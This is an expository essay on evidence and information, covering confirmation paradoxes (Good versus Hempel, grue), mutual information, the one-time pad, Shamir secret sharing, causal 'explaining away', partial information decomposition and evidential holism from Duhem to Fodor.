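Background knowledge can also turn evidence for a hypothesis into evidence against it, as it did with the cancelled train when the alibi was Ben's instead of Ana's. Salmon retells an example of Carnap's about a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win:

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

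Five of the ten players are men, so the probability that a man wins is 50%. Three of the five juniors are men, so learning that a junior won raises the probability to 60%. Learning that a local player won also raises it to 60%. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so if a reader already knows that a local player won, learning that the winner was a junior lowers the probability from 60% to 33%. Readers can therefore correctly take the news that a junior won as evidence for or against a male winner, depending on whether they already know that the winner was local.

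The statistician I. J. Good used a similar reversal in a dispute with the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel had noticed that two plausible assumptions seem to lead to the strange result that a white shoe supports "All crows are black". The first is that an instance of a generalisation supports it, as a black crow supports "All crows are black". The second is that whatever supports a hypothesis also supports any logically equivalent one. A white shoe is an instance of "All non-black things are non-crows", which is equivalent to "All crows are black".

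Many Bayesians reply that the shoe does support the hypothesis, but only negligibly compared with a black raven. Karmon (2026) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Unless we severely restrict a person's starting probabilities, the total support from all the non-black non-ravens they expect to see is not negligible compared with the total from all the black ravens they expect to see. Shifts too small to notice individually may therefore matter when added together.

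Good (1967) rejects the assumption about instances. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, he imagines that we know we are in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

The probability of this is 100 in 1,000,100 in the world where all crows are black, and 1,000 in 1,001,001 in the world with the white crow. A black crow is therefore about 10 times as likely in the world with the white crow. If we first thought the two worlds equally likely, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

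Good also explained why this seems wrong. We learn two things, that the bird is a crow and that it is black. Crows are about ten times as common in the world with the white one, so learning that the bird is a crow counts heavily against "All crows are black". Once we know that it is a crow, learning that it is black slightly supports the hypothesis, because every crow is black in one world and 1,000 out of 1,001 are black in the other. People who feel that a black crow must support the hypothesis may be imagining that they are checking the colour of a bird they already know is a crow.

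Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had changed the evidence. Hempel's assumption was about the statement that a certain object is a black crow, considered without any other information, whereas Good's evidence also included the contents of the two worlds and the random selection. Hempel thought it obvious that adding information can turn support into its opposite. For example, a report of one black crow and another crow that is not black refutes the hypothesis. He still found it undeniable that the report of the black crow, considered alone, supports it.

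Hempel treats Good's background as part of the evidence, while the three-place definition keeps background and evidence separate. Fitelson and Hawthorne point out that the distinction matters in probability but not in deductive logic. Suppose a witness says she saw Ana at the safe, and the investigator later learns that the witness was drunk. Taken together as evidence, the testimony and the drunkenness may still raise the probability that Ana is guilty. But if the testimony is already part of the background, learning that the witness was drunk lowers that probability.

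Fitelson and Hawthorne also find that Hempel's formal theory of confirmation conflicts with his explanation of such cases. In that theory, evidence that confirms a hypothesis without any background knowledge also confirms it whatever background we add. If a black crow supports "All crows are black" by itself, the theory implies that it also does so in both of Good's worlds. Hempel's reply works only if background knowledge can reverse the effect of evidence, which the probabilistic definition allows.

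Good (1968) tried to meet Hempel's demand for a case without background information in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who can handle logic, language and probability but has no experience. The baby thinks it very unlikely that crows exist, so it considers "All crows are black" very probably true, since without crows nothing could make it false. If crows do exist, they may well come in several colours. Seeing a black crow would therefore make the baby less confident that all crows are black.

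Suppose the baby gives the existence of crows a probability of 1% and, if they exist, thinks it equally likely that all of them are black or that only half are. The probability that all crows are black starts at 99.5%. If the baby is equally likely to come across a crow in either case, seeing a black one first lowers that probability to about 67%. The arithmetic is correct, but the example doesn't explain why a mind without experience should start with those numbers. Fitelson and Hawthorne find it unconvincing because Good has no theory of what evidence supports when there is no background information. Hempel has the same difficulty, since he calls the support undeniable without establishing which starting probabilities are correct. Good refuted the claim that an instance supports a generalisation whatever the background information, but not Hempel's narrower claim that it does so when there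 is none.

### Does evidence favour anything by itself?

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that two investigators with exactly the same information need not agree about what it supports. He objects to the idea of an objective "favouring" relation, on which a person's evidence, which can include everything they know, supports one hypothesis over another regardless of any further facts about that person. He accepts that evidence can objectively favour a hypothesis by logically implying it, but most everyday and scientific reasoning goes beyond logical implication.

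His argument develops a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, whose work on aboutness also had a problem with vocabulary. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the remaining emeralds to be like the examined ones, describing the examined ones as green leads us to predict that an emerald first examined in 2100 will be green, while describing them as grue leads us to predict that it will be blue.

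The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't justify dismissing it, because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". Titelbaum proves a more general result about any evidence and two hypotheses with no special logical connections between them. There is a language, rich enough to express all three, in which swapping some of the basic terms turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence the same. A rule based only on the form of the statements therefore can't favour either hypothesis. Favouring one requires treating some properties, such as being green, as special before considering the evidence.

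Learning from experience which properties are special would be circular. The evidence doesn't logically imply the answer, so we would have to work out which answer it favours, and to do that we would already need to know which properties are special. Titelbaum considers whether someone could escape the circle by adjusting a list of special properties and a set of judgements about evidence until the two fit together. If different starting lists lead to different results, what the evidence favours depends on which list the person started with. If every starting list leads to the same result, the method of adjustment must itself treat green differently from grue.

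Defenders of objective favouring can say that we know the special properties without relying on experience. Titelbaum doesn't claim this is impossible, but he thinks nobody has explained how, and he notes that such judgements have a poor record. "Odourless" may once have seemed to name a natural property, but the chemicals that humans can smell have almost no underlying unity. Aristotelian physicists thought that objects below the moon naturally moved in straight lines and objects beyond it in circles, so they grouped things by location in a way that now looks arbitrary.

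Another defence is that evidence objectively favours some hypotheses even though people can't determine which. Titelbaum admits that he has no conclusive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe. Supporters of Copernicus, for example, had mistaken ideas about the basic categories of astronomy, but he thinks they could still tell that their evidence had come to favour a sun-centred system.

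His own view is that what evidence favours also depends on something about the reasoner, such as their language, upbringing or starting probabilities. Subjective Bayesians already think this way. They let people start with different probabilities as long as they follow the rules for combining and updating them. Two people with the same total evidence can then disagree without either being irrational. Standards still apply, because each person's starting probabilities determine what they should conclude from new evidence.

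Both sides can accept that the railway's cancellation matters only given a linking fact such as Ana's alibi. They disagree about whether a complete list of what the investigator knows would determine how much it matters. Titelbaum thinks it would not, because the reasoner's starting point matters too. He argues that we cannot know the special properties without experience, largely because there is no good explanation of how we could, though somebody might still provide one. In practice, people with similar senses and languages will often treat the same properties as special, so the difference may be hard to notice. Titelbaum imagines a rational species that perceives and categorises the world differently. Early in its scientific history, the same observations would favour different hypotheses for that species than for us.

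## Facts that say nothing alone and something together

Information theory can measure how much one fact reveals about another, given a reasoner's starting probabilities. It also provides the clearest cases of joint information, which several facts carry together but none carries alone. For example, the Lisbon coin's result and the report that both coins landed the same way up were each useless for guessing the Oslo result, but together they determined it.

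### Information in bits

A bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Two fair coins have 2 bits of uncertainty, or entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. To calculate the entropy of a question, we multiply the probability of each answer by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, and add up the results.

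The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the entropy of X minus the average entropy of X that remains after someone learns Y. Cover and Thomas prove in *Elements of Information Theory* that I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X), is never negative, and is zero only if X and Y are independent. If it is zero, learning Y would not change the probability of any answer about X. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same difference for someone who already knows Z.

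Cover and Thomas show that conditioning can increase mutual information, using two independent fair coins, here one in Lisbon and one in Oslo. The mutual information between the two results is 0 bits. Now suppose a friend first reports the total number of heads. Half the time the total is zero or two, so the listener already knows both results, and learning the Lisbon result adds 0 bits about Oslo. The other half of the time the total is one, so learning the Lisbon result reveals the Oslo result and adds 1 bit. The conditional mutual information is the average of these cases, half a bit.

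Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when an unlikely piece of news would change the probabilities a lot. With Ana's alibi in the file, the investigator has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her guilt, and finding out whether the 17:40 ran removes only 0.026 bits on average. The average is small because there is only a 2.8% chance that the train was cancelled. But learning that it was cancelled would raise the probability of her guilt from 20% to 71%. It would also increase the investigator's uncertainty to 0.86 bits, because 71% is closer to an even chance than 20% is. Someone protecting a secret therefore can't conclude from a low average that no single item will give it away.

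### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that splits a message into two sheets of random-looking digits. Suppose the message is 1011, one of sixteen equally likely four-digit messages. The sender tosses a fair coin four times to make a key, and then combines the message with the key by writing 0 where their digits match and 1 where they differ:

| Sheet | Digits |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 0 1 1 |
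| Key | 0 1 1 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 1 0 1 |

The receiver combines the ciphertext with the key by the same rule and gets the message back.

A thief who steals only the ciphertext can try every key. The key 0110 gives 1011, the key 1101 gives 0000, and the key 0010 gives 1111. Each of the sixteen keys gives a different message, and the keys are equally likely, so all sixteen messages remain equally likely. A thief who steals only the key has the results of four coin tosses unrelated to the message. Separately, the ciphertext and the key each carry 0 bits about the message, but together they carry all 4.

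Claude Shannon gave the general theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the ciphertext leaves the probability of every message unchanged. The pad achieves this even when some messages are more likely than others, so a thief who is 90% sure that the message is 1011 will still be 90% sure after reading the ciphertext. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages. With three-digit binary keys, for example, a thief could decrypt the ciphertext in at most eight ways, and so could rule out at least eight of the sixteen messages.

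The sender must also use each key only once. If two messages share a key, their ciphertexts differ exactly where the messages differ. Each ciphertext still carries 0 bits by itself, but together they carry 4 of the 8 bits in two unrelated random messages. A thief with both ciphertexts who finds out one message can read the other.

In a properly used one-time pad, the information is in how the ciphertext and the key differ. This is a fact about the pair, just as Ana being taller than Ben is a fact about both heights and not either one alone. The ciphertext 1101 could have come from any four-bit message, and the sender made the key, 0110, without looking at the message. The sender could also have tossed coins to produce 1101 and then worked out that 0110 turns it into the message, 1011. Both procedures produce the same pairs of sheets with the same probabilities, so there is no basis for saying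 that one sheet contains the message and the other only unlocks it. An examiner who searches only one sheet will find no trace of the message.

### Sharing a secret among many people

Checking documents in pairs would expose the pad, but a secret can also be split into more than two pieces. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. He begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. That requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number.

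The simplest version needs two pieces to recover the secret. The secret is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. In this example, the secret is 7 and numbers wrap around at 11, so 13 counts as 2, much as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The sender chooses a slope at random, say 3, and hands out the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5.

Someone who has both the 10 and the 2 knows that the line falls by 8 in one step, which in this arithmetic is the same as rising by 3. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 7. Someone who has only the 10 can draw a line from it to each of the eleven possible secrets, using a different slope each time, and since the slopes are equally likely, the secrets are too.

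The sender can require more pieces by replacing the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. A parabola requires three pieces, and the curve for the eleven scientists, which has six unknown numbers in its formula, requires six. An examiner who tested every single piece and every group of up to five would run 1,023 tests and find 0 bits of information about the secret in each, but any six pieces together reveal the whole secret.

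The six pieces must also come from the same curve. Shamir points out that the sender can issue new pieces for the same secret by drawing a new curve, and that a thief can't combine old pieces with new ones to reach the required number.

### Two causes of one effect

Ciphers split information by design, but independent causes of a common effect can produce joint information without anyone intending it. Suppose the harbour master in the fishing port closes the quay if there is a storm or a strike, and never otherwise. The probability of a storm is 25%, and that of a strike is 10% whatever the weather. A thousand typical mornings would look like this:

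| | Strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 25 (quay closed) | 225 (quay closed) |
| No storm | 75 (quay closed) | 675 (quay open) |

Someone who knows nothing about the quay learns nothing about the weather from news of a strike, because 25 of the 100 strike mornings had a storm, the same 25% as mornings overall. Someone who knows that the quay is closed can rule out the 675 mornings when it was open. Of the remaining 325, 250 had a storm, so the probability of a storm is now about 77%. Learning that there is a strike lowers it to 25%, and learning that there is none raises it to 100%. A report wholly about a labour dispute therefore gives a reader who knows that the quay is closed about 0.53 bits of information about the weather on average.

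In Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2000), the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this "explaining away". Finding that one cause was present makes the other less likely, because the other is no longer needed to explain the effect. Lecture notes from UMass give the example of a patient with a painful, numb tongue who may have COVID or may have burned it. If the patient remembers having a very hot drink, COVID becomes less likely.

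Learning about one cause can also make the other more likely, as when the cancellation made Ana's guilt more likely. Her alibi was the common effect, because the train she named depended on both whether she was lying and which trains ran.

Pearl's rule for finding out which facts stay independent, called d-separation, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. We trace every path between two facts, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether what the reasoner knows blocks it:

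| Pattern | Example | What blocks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Storm → quay closed → post late | Knowing whether the quay is closed |
| Common cause | Boats in port ← storm → power cut | Knowing whether there was a storm |
| Common effect | Storm → quay closed ← strike | Not knowing about the quay or anything that results from its closure |

Two facts are irrelevant to each other, given what the reasoner knows, if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle link of a chain or a common cause blocks the path through it, but knowing a common effect opens the path. UCLA's *CAUSALITY* explains that knowing a later consequence of the common effect also opens the path. A resident who has heard nothing about the quay but notices that the post is late can therefore treat news of a strike as evidence about the weather.

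The rule guarantees irrelevance only if the diagram leaves out no connections. An open path doesn't guarantee relevance, because the probabilities may happen to cancel out. In the one-time pad, an arrow runs directly from the message to the ciphertext, yet the ciphertext carries 0 bits about the message because the key is perfectly random. If the sender's coin favoured heads even slightly, the ciphertext would carry some information about the message.

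### Scoring one item at a time

Suppose a reviewer wants to protect a secret and scores each document by how many bits it reveals about that secret. The whole collection reveals at least as much as its most revealing document, because more data never carries less information, a rule given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. But low scores set no useful maximum. The two sheets of the pad each score 0 and together reveal everything. Adding up the scores can also overstate the total, since two plain copies of the four-digit message score 4 bits each but together reveal only 4.

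The chain rule for mutual information gives the correct sum:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

Here Y is the secret, and X₁ and X₂ are the documents. The reviewer should score the second document for a reader who already has the first. The first sheet of the pad to be released then scores 0, and the other scores 4. The calculation is exact, but to do it the reviewer must know what has already been released and what else the readers know. Governments face the same difficulty when they classify compilations of unclassified facts.

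If the documents are independent of each other once we know the answer to the question, the collection can't reveal more than the sum of their separate scores. Two witnesses whose mistakes are unrelated meet this condition. The pad fails it, because anyone who knows the message can work out the ciphertext from the key. To check the condition, the reviewer has to compare the documents with each other as well as with the secret. Even if it holds, four hundred documents that score 0.01 bits each could together reveal as much as 4 bits.

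### Attempts to divide the information

Knowing how much of a collection's information is repeated and how much is available only by combining items would help a reviewer. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. The recipient needs both letters if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, but needs only one if both contain the same plain message.

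Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that two sources carry about a question into four parts: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what either provides (redundancy) and what only the two together provide (synergy). Each source's mutual information is its unique part plus the redundancy, and the total is the sum of all four parts. These three equations have four unknowns, so one part needs a separate definition. An older measure, interaction information, is synergy minus redundancy, so it is zero in a case Williams and Beer give with half a bit of each.

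Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. For each possible answer, they take the smaller of the amounts that the two sources reveal about it, then average over the answers. Harder, Salge and Polani argued in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that this doesn't fully capture the idea, because two sources can reveal equal amounts without revealing the same thing. Suppose the question is how both the Lisbon coin and the Oslo coin landed. Each result provides 1 of the 2 bits, and since the coins are independent, neither seems to repeat anything in the other. But the two amounts are equal, so under Williams and Beer's definition 1 bit is redundant and the other must be synergy.

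Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. No definition can have all the properties that people want, because some of them are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that one way of dividing information between two sources can't be extended to more sources on Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that three basic requirements can't all be met: no part should be negative, renaming the possible answers should change nothing, and a version of the chain rule should hold when a question has two components.

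Adding sources also makes the problem less determinate. With three sources, there are 18 parts and seven equations, and with four, there are 166 parts and 15 equations.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that joint information, added up across different questions, can exceed the total entropy of the system. In the pad, any two of the message, key and ciphertext determine the third. That makes 4 bits of joint information about each, or 12 in all, but the three together have only 8 bits of entropy. This would be impossible if information were a substance stored in particular places.

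All sides of this disagreement accept that the ciphertext and key together carry 4 bits about the message, which is what someone trying to keep the message secret needs to know.

### What no reasoning can extract

The data processing inequality limits what a reader can learn from facts taken together. Nothing the reader works out from the facts can carry more information about a question than the facts themselves do, so even a clever reader can't answer every question from every collection of facts.

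Cover and Thomas prove it with the chain rule. Let X be the answer to the question, Y everything the reader has, and Z whatever the reader works out from Y, perhaps with the help of some dice. We can add up the information that Y and Z carry together in two orders:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

Z was made from Y and the dice, so it adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y. The second term on the left, I(X; Z | Y), is therefore zero. The last term on the right, I(X; Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y). If the data carry 0 bits about X, so does every conclusion drawn from them. A thief with the pad's ciphertext and unlimited computing power could try all sixteen keys, but would still have the same sixteen possible messages.

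The data here must include both the new fact and the reader's background knowledge, because each can be independent of the question separately while the two together reveal the answer, as the pad shows. The inequality also applies only to reasoning from what the reader already has. A thief who realises there must be a key and finds it in a drawer has obtained new data. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a reader with little time or skill may extract much less than the data contain.

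A fact that carries no information about an answer by itself can help reveal it when combined with background knowledge, but only if the background depends on the answer once the fact is known. This limits the claim that any fact can bear on any question. It follows from the chain rule: what such a fact and the background reveal together equals what the background reveals to someone who already knows the fact. For example, suppose a friend reports that two coins, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, landed the same way up. For someone who has seen heads in Lisbon, the report depends on the Oslo coin, because it would have been different if that coin had landed tails.

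A reader who assumed that the coins landed the same way up would treat the Lisbon result as relevant, but predictions based on it would be right only half the time. Studying every book printed before a fair toss in Oslo, for any length of time, would still leave the probability of heads at one half.

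## Whether the relevant facts can be marked off in advance

Somebody who wants to keep a reader from reaching a conclusion could try to list every fact that bears on it and withhold only those. The proof that almost any two facts have some connecting background doesn't rule this out, because most of the backgrounds it provides are useless in practice. A more serious argument against such lists comes from holism about evidence, the view that evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with a body of other beliefs:

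1. A hypothesis yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions.
2. Those assumptions can come from any field.
3. People discover which assumptions matter in the course of their inquiry.
4. So no boundary that someone draws beforehand by topic is sure to enclose the relevant facts.

Auxiliary assumptions are everything a prediction depends on besides the hypothesis being tested, including linking facts such as Ana's alibi. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that predictions need them, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea to all of science in 1951. Jerry Fodor later used it in a theory of the mind.

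### What a prediction depends on

Morrison's *Evidential Holism* quotes Duhem's remark that a physicist who derives a prediction uses "a whole group of theories accepted by him as beyond dispute". In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from the path they had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. Their calculation also assumed that they knew of every large body pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law, gave up that assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he predicted. The fault was in Newton's law, which Einstein replaced in 1915. In both cases the failed prediction showed only that something in the calculation was wrong.

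The claim that every prediction depends on everything a scientist believes is stronger than Duhem's. Morrison reports that Alan Weir objected to the stronger claim with the compactness theorem from logic. By this theorem, whatever follows from a theory, even an infinitely large one, follows from a finite number of its statements. But the theorem doesn't identify those statements or limit the fields they come from.

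Another reply is that scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, describes the traditional version, which tests an assumption in combination with different hypotheses. An investigator who doubts the railway's record of cancellations could compare it with what other passengers remember. This helps identify the faulty assumption, but each new test has auxiliary assumptions of its own. The investigator now needs to know how well passengers remember cancellations, which is a question for psychologists.

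Elliott Sober accepts as an "unexceptional observation" that scientific statements imply observable consequences only when taken together, but he denies that evidence therefore tests them all together. On his view, a test compares rival hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. If both rivals rely on the same auxiliary assumption, the result can favour one rival without supporting the assumption. When the investigator compares Ana's guilt with her innocence, both calculations assume that the police wrote down the right train. The cancellation favours guilt by 10 to 1, but it is no evidence that the police wrote carefully.

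This seems right, and it prevents support from spreading to every assumption behind a test. But the 10 to 1 ratio still depends on the alibi. Sober's method isolates the hypothesis under test, while someone deciding what to withhold needs to know which assumptions the test relies on.

### Evidence for one part of a theory

Clark Glymour also thought that evidence could support one part of a theory without supporting the rest. His main example was Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The first two describe how any planet moves around the sun. Three well-chosen observations of Mars determine its orbit, and a fourth tests whether Mars follows it. Under the third law, which compares planets, the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its mean distance from the sun is the same for every planet. Observations of Mars alone should therefore support the first two laws but not the third.

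Glymour's "bootstrap" account, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), was meant to explain how a scientist can use one part of a theory to test another without treating any part as beyond question. The scientist may use parts of the theory to calculate, from the observations, a value for every quantity in the hypothesis under test. The observations support the hypothesis if these values fit it and if other possible observations would have led, through the same calculations, to values that did not fit.

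Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, showed that this allows absurd tests. An astronomer who accepts all three laws must also accept two statements that follow from them:

- If Mars obeys the first two laws, Venus has the same ratio as Mars.
- If Mars disobeys the first two laws, Venus has twice the ratio of Mars.

The second statement follows only because the theory rules out its "if" part. The astronomer then observes only Mars. If the observations satisfy the "if" part of the first statement, that statement gives Venus the same ratio, as the third law requires. If they satisfy the "if" part of the second, Venus gets a different ratio, which would refute the law. Under Glymour's rules, the astronomer has tested the third law without observing Venus.

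In 1983 Glymour added a restriction to exclude calculations that depend in this way on the hypothesis under test. Christensen (1990), in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, argues that the revised rules are both too loose and too strict. Suppose a man believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life. He also believes that anyone wearing a sudra, a religious garment, is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. He sees a neighbour in a sudra praying to Ahura Mazda. Under the revised rules, this supports his belief about eternal life. A second man, who thinks that Zoroastrians are the only people who will not have eternal life, can cite the same neighbour as support.

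The revised rules also exclude good evidence. Suppose a researcher believes that all AIDS patients carry a certain virus, and that a patient has a certain antibody if and only if they carry the virus. Finding the antibody in AIDS patients ought to support the first belief, but the rules make it irrelevant.

Christensen illustrates the difficulty with two theories about ravens. One scientist believes that all ravens are black and that all ravens have a certain type of feather. It follows that a raven has the feather if and only if it is black. A second scientist believes that all ravens are black and, as a separate law of nature, that a raven has the feather if and only if it is black. It follows that all ravens have the feather, so the two scientists accept exactly the same statements. Now somebody finds a raven's remains with the feather intact but the colour gone. This supports "All ravens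 are black" for the second scientist but not for the first, because the first accepts the link between feather and colour only because she already believes that all ravens have both.

Christensen concludes that a list of the statements in a theory may not determine what is evidence for what. The list leaves out whether a linking fact has grounds that don't depend on the hypothesis, which is what separates useful linking facts from trivial ones. He suggests that adding probabilities to the statements might provide this information. He doesn't prove that every account like Glymour's must fail, but the raven example is convincing. It also means that someone who knew every statement a reader accepts could still misjudge what the reader would conclude from a new fact.

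Glymour's rules failed, but his observation about Kepler's laws still holds. Evidence can bear on one law and not on another, so holism doesn't mean that a theory gains or loses support only as a whole. Quine accepted this too. According to Morrison, he was happy for scientists to use probability and statistics to assess individual statements. But a calculation that works for one hypothesis may still need assumptions from several fields, and this is the point that matters for a boundary drawn by topic.

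### The age of the sun

Quine first wrote that a prediction involves "the whole of science", and later retreated to "more modest chunks" of it. The modest version is enough to argue against marking off the relevant facts in advance, as long as a chunk can include assumptions from distant fields. The history of Darwin's theory includes a famous example of assumptions from a distant field being relevant.

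In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin proposed that natural selection had produced today's species by accumulating small inherited differences, which takes a very long time. He estimated that erosion had taken about 300 million years to shape the Weald, a region of southern England. He later withdrew the figure, but his theory still required an old earth.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, attacked such estimates in 1862 by asking how long the sun could have been shining. A sun made of coal would have burned out in several thousand years. The best source of energy he knew was gravity, since matter heats up as it falls together. From this and the sun's mass, size and brightness, he concluded that the sun had probably not lit the earth for 100 million years and almost certainly not for 500 million. He also argued from the rate at which the earth loses heat. Darwin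 considered the shortage of time one of the most serious objections to his theory.

Kelvin's conclusion depended on the sun having no unknown source of energy. He himself allowed for such a source when he discussed how much longer the sun would last.

The evidence against his assumption came from people who were not studying the sun or species. In 1896 Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity when a uranium compound darkened a photographic plate. By 1907 scientists had used radioactive decay to estimate that some minerals were more than a billion years old. In 1920 Francis Aston's measurements of atoms showed that four hydrogen atoms have slightly more mass than one helium atom. Arthur Eddington suggested that the sun turns hydrogen into helium and releases the difference as energy. The difference is about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass. If the sun converts a tenth of its mass this way, it can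 shine at its present rate for about 10 billion years. Hans Bethe worked out the nuclear reactions in the late 1930s.

The brightness of the sun was evidence against Darwin's theory for anyone who thought the sun's energy came mainly from gravity, until physicists found that it came from nuclear fusion. Someone trying in 1862 to collect every fact relevant to the origin of species might have included fossils, pigeon breeding and the erosion of cliffs. A very careful collector might have added the sun. Nobody would have listed the mass of a helium atom, which later helped physicists identify fusion as the source, partly because helium had not yet been isolated.

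A defender of boundaries could answer that the right topic was "anything that bears on the age of the earth", which would have covered the helium atom. But the collector would have needed nuclear physics to apply that rule, because it describes facts by what people can infer from them.

### A rabbit and an exploding star

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) credits the philosopher Louise Antony with an example that connects astronomy and archaeology. Her chapter is called "Rabbit-Pots and Supernovas". The best-known rabbit pot comes from the Mimbres people of what is now New Mexico and shows a rabbit curled into a crescent, with a small sunburst at the tip of one foot.

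By itself, the picture shows only a rabbit. The Roanoke Times gives the facts that link it with the sky. Early peoples of Middle America used the rabbit as a symbol of the moon, and on the morning of 5 July 1054 a new object appeared close to the crescent moon, bright enough to see in daylight for many days. It was a supernova, the explosion of a star, and its remains are the Crab Nebula. According to Scientific American's *‘Supernova’ Cave Art Myth Debunked*, Chinese records suggest that it was brighter than every star and planet and took two years to fade.

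Given these links, the pot is evidence that people in North America saw the explosion. Astronomers gain a record besides those of the Chinese observers, and archaeologists gain an explanation of the sunburst and an earliest date for the painting. The rabbit is probably the weakest link, because it is only an inference that the Mimbres shared the Middle American symbol, based partly on the many crescent-shaped rabbits in their art.

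In 1955 the photographer William C. Miller published two similar pictures, paintings from caves in northern Arizona that seemed to show a crescent moon and a star. For decades experts connected such rock art with the supernova of 1054. The astronomer E. C. Krupp visited all the main sites for a project that drew on 35 years of fieldwork. He thinks the two Arizona paintings are unlikely to record the event, and he finds none of the main star-and-crescent images a satisfactory picture of it. If he is right, astronomers can learn nothing about the supernova from those paintings. His criticism does not extend to the pot, but in both cases what the picture shows is in dispute, so nobody could have sorted the evidence by topic first.

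Antony wrote to defend the use of psychological data in linguistics. A similar dispute continues in philosophy. Stainton (2025), in *The Role of Psychology in the Philosophy of Language*, asks whether philosophers of language may rely on evidence such as brain scans, clinical case histories and experiments on speech processing. He considers arguments that such evidence is irrelevant and rejects them. Specialists can therefore disagree about which fields bear on their own subject, even when they know those fields well.

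People can sometimes list the relevant facts in advance. A laboratory that tests blood for alcohol has a checklist of things that can distort the result, and the checklist usually works. It exists because earlier researchers found out what distorts such tests, sometimes after getting wrong results. Experience can make a boundary around the relevant facts reliable for a familiar question answered in familiar ways. The boundary is less reliable when the question is new, or when a reader may use a method that the people who drew it never considered.

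### Fodor's argument about the mind

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception and language are handled by separate mental systems that each work with their own information. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The visual system apparently can't use what the viewer has just learned. Fodor called such a system informationally encapsulated, meaning that it can draw only on its input and its own store of information.

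He distinguished encapsulation, which limits the information a system can use, from domain specificity, which limits the questions it answers. A system for recognising faces has a narrow domain, whatever information it uses. The distinction matters for containment because the answer to a narrow question can depend on facts from many fields, as the question of Ana's guilt depended on a timetable.

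Fodor argued that the systems with which people form beliefs are not encapsulated. He took scientific reasoning as his model and attributed two properties to it. The first is isotropy, which means that anything a scientist knows may be relevant to anything else the scientist should believe. In his words, "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think of ways to connect them. The second, which he named after Quine, is that the support for a hypothesis also depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as how simple it is and how much of it the hypothesis would force people to give up. An encapsulated system could have neither property, because it would have no access to most of what the person knows.

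Fodor's argument depends on an analogy between science and everyday thinking, but most people don't consult botany before forming a belief about the stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his conclusion requires only that ordinary belief formation be too wide-ranging to be encapsulated, even if it is less wide-ranging than science, and this is hard to deny.

Whether a perceptual belief is reasonable can depend on what else a person knows. Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, imagines a guest who sees two peaches in a bowl and believes that there are peaches there. The belief seems reasonable without any argument from other beliefs. But if the guest knows that the host works for a company that makes wax fruit, the guest should no longer conclude that the bowl contains peaches, even though it looks the same.

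Cornwell's solution is that an adult's perception can by itself support a belief about appearances, such as that there seem to be peaches in the bowl. The guest should then check this against other beliefs before concluding that there are peaches. This is a plausible but small exception to holism, because it covers only the belief about how the bowl looks. A fact about the host's job could still affect what the guest should believe is in it.

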